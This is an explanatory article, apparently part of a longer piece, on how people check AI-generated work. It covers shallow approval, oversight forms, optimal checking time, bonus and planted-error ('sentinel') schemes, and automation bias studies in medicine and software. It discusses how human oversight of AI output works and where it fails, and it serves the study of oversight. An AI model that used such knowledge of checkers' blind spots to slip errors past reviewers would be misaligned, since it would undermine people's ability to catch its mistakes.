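# How professional checking of AI-generated work affects shared knowledge

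## What it means to check AI-generated work

Checking AI-generated work means comparing it with evidence, sources or one's own judgement before anyone relies on it. A radiologist does this when she reads a scan that software has already marked, and a lawyer does it when he looks up the cases in an AI-drafted brief. Programmers do it daily, and many software projects keep public records of who approved which change, so much of the research on checking comes from programming. Oversight is the wider arrangement that determines who checks the work, when, and with what power to correct or stop it.

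Suppose an online shop occasionally charges a customer twice. This happens only when the payment company responds so slowly that the shop's program times out and resends the request. A programmer describes the symptom to an AI system and asks for a fix. The system proposes a few lines of code that check whether the payment company has already recorded a payment for the order, and resend the request only if it hasn't. The code is readable and passes the project's tests.

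The programmer is still uneasy, because none of those tests covers a first payment that is still going through when the program checks on it. She writes a test for that case. The payment company has no record of the first payment yet, so the program sends a second request, both payments complete, and the customer pays twice. She changes the repair so that every request for an order carries the same unique key, and the payment company carries out only one payment per key. Then she writes half a page on the cause and posts it where other programmers can find it.

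This case adds an AI system to an example from *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), in which an engineer diagnoses a rare fault in a running system and could write it up for strangers.

### What a check can produce

The programmer's work produced a decision, a record and some practice. The decision, to reject the first version and accept the second, applies only to this repair. The record is the half page and the new test, which stays in the project and will fail if anyone reintroduces the mistake. The practice is her own, gained by working out once more what can go wrong between two steps of a program, and she may suspect such a problem sooner next time.

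A check can produce some of these results without the others. If she had fixed the code and told nobody, the shop would have its decision and she would have her practice, but the next programmer with the same fault would have to solve it from scratch. If she had passed the problem to a colleague, the colleague would have gotten the practice.

Long before AI wrote code, software researchers noticed that the decision to accept or reject a change may not be the most valuable part of reviewing it. Code review, in which programmers read each other's changes before the project adopts them, became a formal discipline with Fagan's inspections at IBM in 1976. Later studies of everyday review found that it catches fewer bugs than its reputation suggests. *The End of Code Review* (2026) recounts that Czerwonka and colleagues, studying Microsoft, found that reviewers missed deep logic errors and that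 review was mainly valuable for maintainability and passing on knowledge. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Feng and colleagues found guidance that teaches in 27.41% of the proposed changes they examined in open-source projects. *The End of Code Review* argues that AI agents should replace human inspection. If they do, programmers will need another way to share the knowledge they used to pass on through review.

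A written record also saves work for people who check the same thing later. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, makes this point about scientific papers. Each reader who wants to know whether a claim holds must rebuild the argument behind it, unless the author has set out its structure.

### Approval without reading

Suppose the programmer sees the tests pass and approves the first repair without reading it. The project's history shows her name, the date and the word "approved", just as it would if she had spent an hour checking. But she would have approved the repair whatever the code contained, so nobody can learn anything about the code from her approval. She has also written nothing that others can use and practised no skills. This is shallow oversight, which means approving work without examining it enough to find the errors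 that checking is meant to catch.

Researchers have difficulty telling from review records whether anyone properly checked a piece of work. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) that AI agents had written for projects on the hosting site GitHub. They found no recorded review for 61.38% of them. In projects where both people and agents contributed, the share without review was 28.92% for agents' changes and 34.52% for people's, so the overall figure probably reflects the kind of project that uses agents more than any special neglect of their code. Someone may also have read a change without leaving a record, and a recorded review may not mean that anyone read the change. Duma and colleagues tried to separate remarks such as "lgtm" (looks good to me) from real evaluation,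 but they found no stable boundary and put both in one category.

In the GitHub data that Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, independent review is either more or less common for agents' changes than for people's, depending on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as the reviewer or the author. The researchers turned instead to what practitioners write about review and used it to build a theory. In this theory, reading code closely improves the reviewer's skill, strengthens the team's sense of owning the code and helps pass on knowledge. Shallow reading weakens all three, and less skilled reviewers then read less well. The theory is only a proposal, based on blogs and forum threads that nobody checked against practice, but it suggests how approving code without reading it could harm reviewers and their teams.

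### The main forms of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when there seems to be a risk. Someone who is responsible for the output but cannot understand it or cannot stop it provides what the paper calls an illusion of control. The forms of oversight below differ in when the person acts and what she has in front of her.

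| Form | When the person acts | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Full review before release | When the work is finished, before anyone uses it | Every item, with the AI's answer |
| Review of a sample | Before or after release | A chosen fraction of the items |
| Review of uncertain cases | Before release | Only the items that the system marks as uncertain |
| Independent judgement first | Before seeing the AI's answer | The bare case, and the AI's answer afterwards |
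| Two readers | Before release | The same case, each reader separately |
| Approval of an agent's actions | During the work, before a given action | The proposed action and some of its context |
| Audit afterwards | After release | Logs, outcomes and complaints |

Whether the double charge is caught depends on the form of checking. Full review catches it only if the reviewer thinks of a payment still in progress. Review of uncertain cases misses it if the system has marked its repair as safe, and sampling misses it unless the repair is in the sample. A programmer who sketches her own repair first might choose the unique key, and comparing the two designs would then help her notice the gap. An audit finds the fault after customers have complained. A later section covers research on how well these forms of checking perform.

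Checking an AI agent's work can include approving its actions, because agents edit files, run commands and send messages as well as draft text. They often do this in long chains. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action in such a chain, and recommends requiring human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and how reversible the action is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that if an agent asks for approval only after doing something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control.

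Policy documents often classify human oversight by the person's position: someone "in the loop" approves each decision, someone "on the loop" monitors and steps in at exceptions, and someone "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests layering these roles according to the stakes. The labels don't indicate whether the person forms an independent view. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) treats that as a separate dimension, since an overseer in any of these positions may judge the case independently or rely largely on the system's account of it.

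Oversight can also begin before there is anything to check. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. They found that the developers set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent may never delete, and drafted plans with the agent. The developers rarely watched it work, and they talked most about reviewing the result.

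### Catch rate, false alarm rate and escaped errors

If an AI system produces 100 repairs and 10 contain a mistake, a checker might reject 8 of the 10 faulty repairs and 9 of the 90 sound ones. Her catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that she identifies as wrong, is then 80%. Her false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that she rejects or flags, is 10%. The two faulty repairs she misses are escaped errors, which are errors still present when someone hands over or publishes the checked work. A mistake that she catches but corrects badly would also be an escaped error.

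A colleague who approves all 100 without reading them has a catch rate and a false alarm rate of zero, and he misses all 10 errors. Yet he gives the right verdict 90 times, while she gives it 89 times (8 rejections and 81 approvals). Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of checking. Some studies report a different number, the share of flags that were mistaken. For her, that is 9 out of 17, or 53%, although her false alarm rate is only 10%.

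Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which repairs were faulty. Experimenters know because they plant the errors. A firm usually learns of an error its checkers missed when the error does damage, and may never learn of the others.

### General knowledge, context-specific knowledge and the learning externality

The programmer learned how long her shop's program waits before it resends a request, and which file holds that instruction. This is context-specific knowledge, or knowledge about one case, and is useful only in her shop. She also learned, or relearned, that checking a condition and then acting on it is unsafe whenever the condition can change in between. That is general knowledge, which also applies to seat reservations and bank transfers. Acemoglu and colleagues treat the two kinds of knowledge as complements. For example, a doctor who has observed a patient's symptoms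 closely can do little with them if she does not understand the disease.

People often gain knowledge about a particular case and more general knowledge through the same effort. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a physician who works through a difficult diagnosis. She learns what is wrong with her patient, and a little of what she learns becomes part of shared medical knowledge. She does all the work but gains nothing from the benefit to other physicians and their patients. Economists use the term "externality" for an effect on others that a person does not take into account. The learning externality is the benefit that one person's learning gives to others and for which that person is not paid.

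The programmer's half-page write-up shows the externality clearly, because it benefited strangers. Her employer only needed the shop to stop charging people twice, and correcting the code achieved that. The write-up also took extra time, whereas the physician's contribution came partly as a by-product, so a busy programmer can skip the write-up without affecting the repair. When an AI system supplies the answer to her specific case, she has less need to study the fault in the first place. Acemoglu and colleagues build a formal model on that observation, and a later section describes the model.

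### Correct, and understood

Knowing that a repair works is different from knowing why it works. The programmer could have run her new test on the second version, seen a single charge, and stopped there, with good evidence that the repair was correct for that case. Because she also knows why it works, she can predict that the double charges would return if the shop moved to a payment company that ignores such keys.

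In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured how well people find errors in code they wrote alone, code they produced with a large language model (a program trained on existing text to generate text and code), and code they had never seen. The 35 participants were a mix of students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one small piece of code alone and another with the model, and read only the description of a third task. All the code had to pass the experimenters' tests. The experimenters then planted errors in it and asked the participants to find them. On average, participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they wrote alone, 80% in code they produced with the model, and 66.9% in code they had never seen.

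The gap between the first two figures is modest. Participants took about 30 seconds longer to go through the assisted code but had saved about ten minutes in producing it, so the assistance seems worthwhile on tasks this small. Memory also accounts for part of the gap, since participants said they had remembered the original code for 59.3% of the errors they found in their own work, against 34.3% in the assisted work. The model was also fairly small, and the experimenters ran it on their own machines with its reasoning mode off. The experiment does not show what happens in a large system months later. But the direction of the gap fits the participants' own accounts. Ten of them, including one who said "tests pass, zap, done", admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially.

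Practitioners disagree about whether anyone needs to understand code that passes its tests. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said that nobody would need to look at the code again if people could guarantee that the tests capture everything the software should do. Another read and approved every line, because colleagues make decisions in meetings that rely on his knowing how the code works. The first position is coherent, but the guarantee it depends on is hard to give. The shop's tests all passed, and the missing test was written only because somebody understood how payments fail.

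An older argument supports the second developer. Four decades ago, the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that a program's essential content is a theory in its programmers' heads, which documents cannot fully express, and that the program dies when those programmers disperse. Naur was thinking of understanding that a team once had and then lost, but *Epistemological Debt* (2026) points out that with generated code, that understanding may never have formed in anyone.

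A plausible explanation from the AI system may not give the person who reads it lasting understanding, warns a practitioner whose account appears in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026). The paper also concludes that a review reveals missing understanding only if the reviewer probes the reasoning behind the code as well as its behaviour. If a reviewer asks the programmer who approved the repair unread whether it works, she can truthfully answer that the tests pass. But she would have to read the code to say what happens if the first payment is still going through.

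## How much checking pays, and who has a reason to do it

The programmer found the flaw in the AI system's repair because she thought about slow payments and wrote a test for them. If she checked a hundred sound repairs as carefully, she would spend days on them and find nothing. How long she should check depends on how often the system is wrong, how quickly she can find an error, and how much harm a missed error would do.

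In a 1946 report for the US Navy and in later work, B. O. Koopman showed how to divide a limited search effort among places where a target might be. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies Koopman's results to AI drafts. It is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to test it, but the derivation is short.

### The best checking time

Suppose a draft contains at most one error, with probability q. If there is an error, a checker needs κ (kappa) minutes on average to find it. She has no idea where it is, so until she finds it, her chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same. The probability that she finds it within V minutes is then 1 − exp(−V/κ). If κ is 5 minutes, she finds 63% of errors within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15.

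Repairing an error takes R minutes. An escaped error costs c minutes, which somebody has to spend later on putting things right, so finding it saves c − R minutes. At the start of a check, each minute has a probability of about q/κ of turning up an error and therefore saves q(c − R)/κ minutes on average. The check is worth starting only if this is more than the one minute it takes, which means that q must be above a threshold:

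q† = κ/(c − R)

The longer she checks, the more likely it is that she has already found any error there was. The expected saving from another minute shrinks in proportion to exp(−V/κ), and she should stop when it has fallen to one minute. That gives the best checking time, where ln is the natural logarithm:

V* = κ ln(q/q†)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, so an escaped error takes up ten hours of somebody's time. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%, and checking isn't worth the time if the system is wrong less often than that. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the best check lasts about 8.9 minutes and catches 83% of the errors. A longer check would catch more, but the extra minutes would exceed the time they saved.

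A check can also produce a record and give the checker practice, but the formula includes neither. Anyone who values these would want longer checks than the formula gives, and some checking even of systems below the threshold.

### Why better AI first makes work faster

The table below applies Lijo's formulas to the same example for AI systems of different quality.

| AI error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Drafts that go out wrong |
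|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

The checker stops once the share of drafts with an undiscovered error is down to 0.85%. As the system's error rate falls from 20% to 1%, she reaches that point sooner and saves time, but the same share of finished drafts has an error. That share falls only when the system's own error rate is below 0.85%, and then she doesn't check at all.

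Here, a well-informed checker who spends the right amount of time on a system that is wrong once in a hundred drafts catches only 15% of its errors. A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove that oversight is shallow unless one also knows how much harm a missed error does.

In this example, making errors easier to find would shorten checks and let fewer errors through. If tests or links to sources halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the best check at an error rate of 5% would shorten to 6.2 minutes, and only 0.42% of drafts would go out with errors. Lijo has not tested this prediction.

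### The cost of over-trust

Suppose the system is wrong 5% of the time but the checker believes it is wrong only 0.5% of the time. Her estimate is below the threshold, so she doesn't check. She finishes about 9.3 minutes sooner than a well-informed colleague, who spends 8.9 minutes on checking and an average of 0.4 on repairs. But 5% of her drafts go out with an error that leads to 600 minutes of lost time, an average of 30 minutes per draft. Her colleague's average is 14.4 minutes per draft, including checking, repairs and escaped errors, so over-trust wastes about 15.6 minutes per draft.

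Trusting the system too little loses less time than trusting it too much. A checker who believes it is wrong half the time spends 20.4 minutes checking instead of 8.9, but she also catches more errors, so her net loss is only 7 minutes. Her employer may still prefer a colleague who over-trusts the system, because the time he saves is visible at once, while his errors cause problems later, often in another department.

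Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find a similar asymmetry in a different model, where a worker divides limited effort among many projects. If workers overrate the AI system, a more capable system can reduce their total output over some range, because they withdraw effort faster than the system improves. If they underrate it, output still rises as the system improves, but more slowly. The firm may even profit from their distrust, because distrustful workers take on fewer projects and do them more carefully, and the firm pays for AI use on each project.

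Evidence from people is harder to interpret. Lijo re-examines an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who deliberately gave consultants a task that GPT-4, a 2023 model, handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. Using GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes per answer but led to 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so it saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. Consultants who trusted GPT-4 too much would produce this pattern, but those who knew how unreliable it was and thought that little depended on the answer might have worked just as fast.

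### When checking can stop

A firm can stop checking once the system's error rate is below q†, but it has to examine drafts to learn the rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, the firm must audit about 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no errors, because if the rate were exactly 0.85%, 352 drafts in a row would be correct by chance about 5% of the time.

The firm needs roughly 3/q† clean audits, so the number grows with the stakes. If an escaped error used up 100 hours instead of ten, the firm would need about 3,600. The calculation is valid only if the auditors miss nothing, and it applies only to the system they audited, so a new version would need new evidence.

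As long as the firm reviews every draft, review time limits how much AI can speed up the work. Lijo illustrates this limit with GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks. Experts needed about 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to grade a draft, used here as a proxy for review time. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. Even if every draft were perfect, producing and reviewing one would take 113.5 minutes, so the work could go at most 3.6 times as fast.

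The roughly 100-fold speedup that OpenAI announced for these tasks counts only the model's time. GDPval estimates that experts using GPT-5 would work 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast, assuming they redo every unsatisfactory draft from scratch. Newer models can come closer to the ceiling by making fewer mistakes, but even an instant draft would raise the ceiling only to 3.7. To go beyond that, people have to review faster or review less. A later section covers what happens when a whole field has more drafts than it can review.

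### How far the model can be trusted

Several of these results assume that every minute of checking is equally productive. A checker who starts with the most suspicious passages finds errors faster at first, while one who must understand the whole draft before judging any of it finds them later. When Lijo tried detection curves for both cases, the logarithmic rule for the best checking time failed, and the share of drafts sent out with errors no longer stayed constant as the system improved.

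If the checker stops as soon as she finds an error, slightly more errors escape when the system is better. Errors escape in 0.84% of drafts when the system is wrong 2% of the time, and in 0.60% when it is wrong 30% of the time. The basic effect of over-trust is more robust, because under any detection curve, a checker who underestimates the error rate spends no more time than a well-informed one and lets through at least as many errors. The limit on speed doesn't depend on the curve either.

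Lijo also tested part of the model in an experiment with AI reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, made by the company Anthropic, reviewed briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. Lijo had planted a wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost, so looking up all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

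When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer looked up more figures as the rate rose, which matches the model's prediction. But in 96% of reviews it looked up either everything or nothing, rather than adjusting gradually. Lijo then gave it briefs with a 30% error rate and told it the rate was only 3%. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Based on the times given in the instructions, it saved 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work.

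Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% figure as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the figure was unverified but didn't look anything up.

The experiment supports the claim that over-trust makes work faster and worse, at least for one AI model that was told the costs. It could not test whether the share of briefs sent out with errors stays the same as the error rate changes, because nine lookups always exposed the planted error. A person checking a legal brief has no such guarantee and must also guess what a missed error will cost.

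### When the checker does not pay for the error

The model so far assumes that the checker counts the full loss from an escaped error, whoever bears it. Employees usually bear only part of that loss. Suppose that an escaped error loses the firm 600 minutes but loses the checker only 60, in rework and an awkward meeting. With c at 60, her threshold is 5/50, or 10%, so she has no reason to check a system that is wrong 5% of the time, although the firm would like her to spend 8.9 minutes on every draft.

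The firm could try to close the gap by paying her a bonus for every draft that turns out to be correct. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 why this becomes expensive as AI improves, and called the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. A simple version takes a few lines. Suppose that checking a draft costs the employee effort that she values at $2, and that she catches 80% of errors when she checks. If she approves everything unread, she earns the bonus B with probability 1 − q. If she checks, the probability rises by 0.8q. Checking is therefore worth her while only if 0.8qB is at least $2, or

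B ≥ $2/(0.8q).

The bonus must be $25 when the AI system is wrong 10% of the time and $250 when it is wrong 1% of the time, because a check at the lower rate is only a tenth as likely to change her pay. The firm also has to pay the bonus for nearly every draft, since nearly all of them are right whether she checks or not. If an escaped error costs the firm $1,000, her check at the 1% rate saves it $8 on average and costs her $2 of effort, so the check is worth making, but the firm won't pay $250 for it.

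Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct results and workers care only about average earnings, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/q. Under more elaborate schemes, such as a bonus that depends on the accuracy of a whole batch, the payment still grows without limit, but they prove only that it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/q. The tenfold rise is therefore proven only for simple bonuses.

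The proofs assume that pay can't fall below zero. If the firm could fine the employee $250 for each wrong draft, she would have the same reason to check, and the firm would rarely collect the fine. But few employees would accept such terms, because even a careful checker misses some errors. The proofs also leave out pride in one's work and fear of losing a licence, which may matter more to a doctor than to someone who labels pictures for a few cents each. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

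A firm that can't afford the bonus may rely on the AI system alone and accept occasional failures, or put off adopting it. Such a firm may even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, according to Knowledge at Wharton. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) had already reported a similar result from a separate model, in which a firm that wants effort from its employee invests less in making the AI system reliable.

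### Whether to delegate at all

Employees often decide for themselves whether to use AI on a task. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do the task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. She weighs her effort against what she gains from success, while her employer usually has more at stake in success and bears less of the effort.

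Small differences between workers can lead to very different choices. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI system gets 65% right. She gains 8 units from a right answer and loses 6 from a wrong one. Working by hand therefore brings her an average of 4.5 units, minus her effort, and delegating without checking brings her an average of 3.1 units for no effort. If she doesn't check well enough for checking to be worthwhile, she does the task by hand as long as it takes less than 1.4 units of effort. If it takes slightly more, she delegates it, and her success rate drops from 75% to 65%.

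A worker who is good at finding the AI system's errors also delegates, but checking is worth her effort, and she gets about 80% of tasks right. Both workers are better off than before, and neither misjudges the system. Their employer gains when she delegates but loses when the other worker does. Huang and colleagues also find that better AI or stronger incentives can make matters worse over some ranges. These results come from a model with chosen numbers, so they don't show how many real workers belong to each type.

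### Paying for the check itself

The contracting paradox arises because a correct result is such weak evidence that anyone checked it. To detect checking directly, Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant an error in a small share of drafts, which they call sentinel tasks, and pay a bonus only when the checker corrects one. If the firm plants errors in 5% of drafts and the employee is the same as before, checking gives her a 4% chance per draft of earning the bonus. A $50 bonus is then worth an average of $2 per draft, enough to cover her $2 of effort. The firm pays this on top of her ordinary wage, and the amount stays the same however reliable the AI system becomes.

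The scheme works only if the checker can't tell planted errors from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI system's answers or reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. Real mistakes are more convincing, but the firm needs a stock of them, and a very reliable system produces few. Planting errors is easiest in work such as data labelling, the main application Yin and colleagues consider. A believable flaw in a legal brief takes an expert time to invent, and the firm must make sure that nobody files the flawed version. Payment can't prevent every missed error, since people's attention fails even when they want to find errors, as the next section describes.

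A firm could instead reward visible signs of independent work. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying people extra for right answers they work out themselves. Without this bonus, if a person values the effort of working out an answer at one penny and a right answer earns her six pence, she gains by working it out only when she is at least 17 percentage points more likely to be right than the AI system.

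They tested this on 180 online workers, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, the workers saw an AI system's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or solve the picture themselves. One group earned six pence for every right answer. A second earned three pence, plus three more whenever they had chosen to solve the picture. The third group's extra payment was six pence, available only when the system's confidence was low.

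| Payment scheme | Share of AI answers accepted without solving | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every picture | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only where AI confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The bonus on every picture made people look more independent, while their accuracy fell slightly. Many chose to solve a picture and then gave the AI system's answer, which they had just seen. Some may have agreed with it, but others wrote that they had done it for the money. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point overall, and by about seven on pictures that people classify better than the system does. It also made the work more tiring, and people finished fewer pictures.

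The gains are small, and sorting pictures for pennies is very different from professional work. The gaming would probably be worse in an office, where checkers paid for written comments or logged minutes may produce them without much thought.

The targeted bonus did better because it drew effort to the cases where the AI system was likely to be wrong. Knowledge at Wharton recommends designing systems to support this targeting, by making them predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose the system in the bonus example is wrong 1% of the time overall, but all its errors fall in one recognisable tenth of the drafts. It is then wrong in 10% of those drafts, so a bonus of $25 is enough there and the firm needs to pay none elsewhere.

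The same concentration of errors helps a checker who bears the full loss from them, provided somebody knows which drafts are doubtful. By Lijo's formulas, she would spend 12.3 minutes on each doubtful draft and none on the others, about 1.2 minutes per draft on average. Fewer than one draft in a thousand would go out wrong, compared with more than eight when the errors are spread evenly.

### Why a supervisor may never learn how good the machine is

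People may not learn from experience when an AI system is reliable. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows why. In one example, a machine recommends whether to perform a biopsy, and a doctor makes the final decision. If the doctor performs the biopsy, the tissue shows whether the machine was right. If she decides against it, she gets no result and learns nothing about the machine from that patient.

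Suppose a doctor suspects that an AI recommends too many biopsies, and she overrules it whenever a patient looks healthy to her. Their biopsies would show whether the AI notices something she misses, but she never gets those results. Because every case matters, she does what seems best for each patient and never orders a biopsy just to test the AI. Seeing more patients doesn't necessarily help, since the same kind of result is always missing.

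*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* identifies conditions under which such a supervisor never makes up her mind about the machine, regularly overruling it but never ignoring it altogether. She may also come to believe that the machine is better than she is when it isn't. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, an account from ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers teach, points out that people who often overrule a machine are not necessarily prejudiced against it. Their working conditions may keep them from finding out how good it is.

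A checker who approves drafts without reading them has a similar problem. If she learns of only a few of the errors she let through, nothing corrects her excessive trust in the drafts.

A firm can get a fair estimate of an AI system's error rate by choosing drafts at random and examining them fully, whatever the checker thought of them. Planted errors can't replace these audits, because they measure how many errors the checker catches, not how many the system makes. A hospital can't biopsy patients at random, but it can follow up those who didn't have a biopsy. Once a system's error rate is below the threshold, an audit takes more time than it saves on that draft. But without audits, the firm wouldn't notice if a new version of the system or a new kind of task pushed the error rate back above the threshold.

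## Why people who check AI output miss errors

Paying a checker for each error she corrects helps only if she can find the errors. Capable people who want to find them still miss many, for several reasons. Researchers call much of this automation complacency or automation bias. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less because it usually works. Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system didn't flag it.

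### Watching a system that usually works

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how engineers of industrial plants and cockpits automated a process because a computer could control it better than a person, and then asked a person to make sure the computer was working. Citing Mackworth's vigilance research from 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. The classic remedy was to make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers who have to tick off each paragraph of an AI draft may likewise do so without noticing what it says.

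In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people notice malfunctions that an automatic system misses. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing what it had missed. The constant share was high for some and low for others, so the comparison shows the effect of steady performance more directly than the effect of good performance.

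People detected the failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the routine was. They could evidently see the failures, but missed them when they also had to steer and manage fuel. A professional who checks AI drafts between meetings and other cases is more like the participants who had several tasks.

### Looking only where the system points

People notice problems in the things they are already looking at. Bainbridge observed that operators who control a plant by hand spot abnormal values in the variables they use, but may overlook changes in the others. Similarly, software that marks suspicious passages in a document can lead the reader to focus on the marks and skim the rest. If the AI system that repaired the online shop's code had listed the three risks it had considered, a reviewer might have examined all three carefully and never thought about a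 payment that was still being processed.

Checkers have good reason to follow such flags, because some are valuable. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate teaching videos, first alone and then with scores and comments from an AI system. One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. All 12 raters accepted the explanation when they watched alone, and one reported lacking the knowledge to judge it. The AI system identified the mistake. But a rater who relies on the system to find such mistakes has no way to catch the ones it misses.

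### Starting from the AI's answer

Someone who sees an answer before forming her own tends to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast). Each image came with a suggested grade from a simulated AI system that the radiologists believed was a new product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

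| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists gave the grade suggested by the AI about 80% of the time when it was right, and gave a wrong grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. If most of those wrong grades were the suggested ones, the AI influenced the radiologists about as much whether it was right or wrong.

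The table compares wrong advice with right advice, so part of the gap may come from losing the benefit of good advice. But wrong advice also appears to do harm of its own. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises another simulated study, in which 223 health professionals' diagnostic accuracy fell significantly below baseline when they received incorrect AI recommendations.

People who form their own judgement before seeing an AI system's can still be swayed by its errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI system's estimate, and could then revise their own. The important distinction was whether the percentage was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI system's side of that threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct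 judgement in 38.

The 38 harmful changes are about 7% of all the assessments. Since that total includes assessments where the advice was right, the risk when the advice was wrong must have been higher. Harmful changes were no more frequent under time pressure, but the experts' final estimates were less accurate. The sample was too small for firm conclusions about the effects of time pressure.

### Fluent text and citations that seem to fit

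People tend to judge text true when it is easy to read, according to earlier research cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026). A language model gives reasons for its answer, and it writes them fluently whether or not they are right. In a person's draft, an awkward passage often shows where the writer was unsure. A model can skip a necessary step in a paragraph that still reads smoothly, so the style doesn't alert the reader to the gap.

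Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, ran a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 to find out how wrong AI advice affects physicians. Forty-four physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI and critically evaluating its output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

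In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, blinded assessors scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians who received unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received the flawed set averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed set had errors in only three. If those errors did not affect the other three cases, the adjusted difference on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

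In the trial covered by NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The trial had no group without AI, but it shows that flawed advice led to worse diagnoses than sound advice did. It doesn't show how much the writing contributed, because it didn't vary how fluent the advice was, though the article describes the danger as a "fluency trap".

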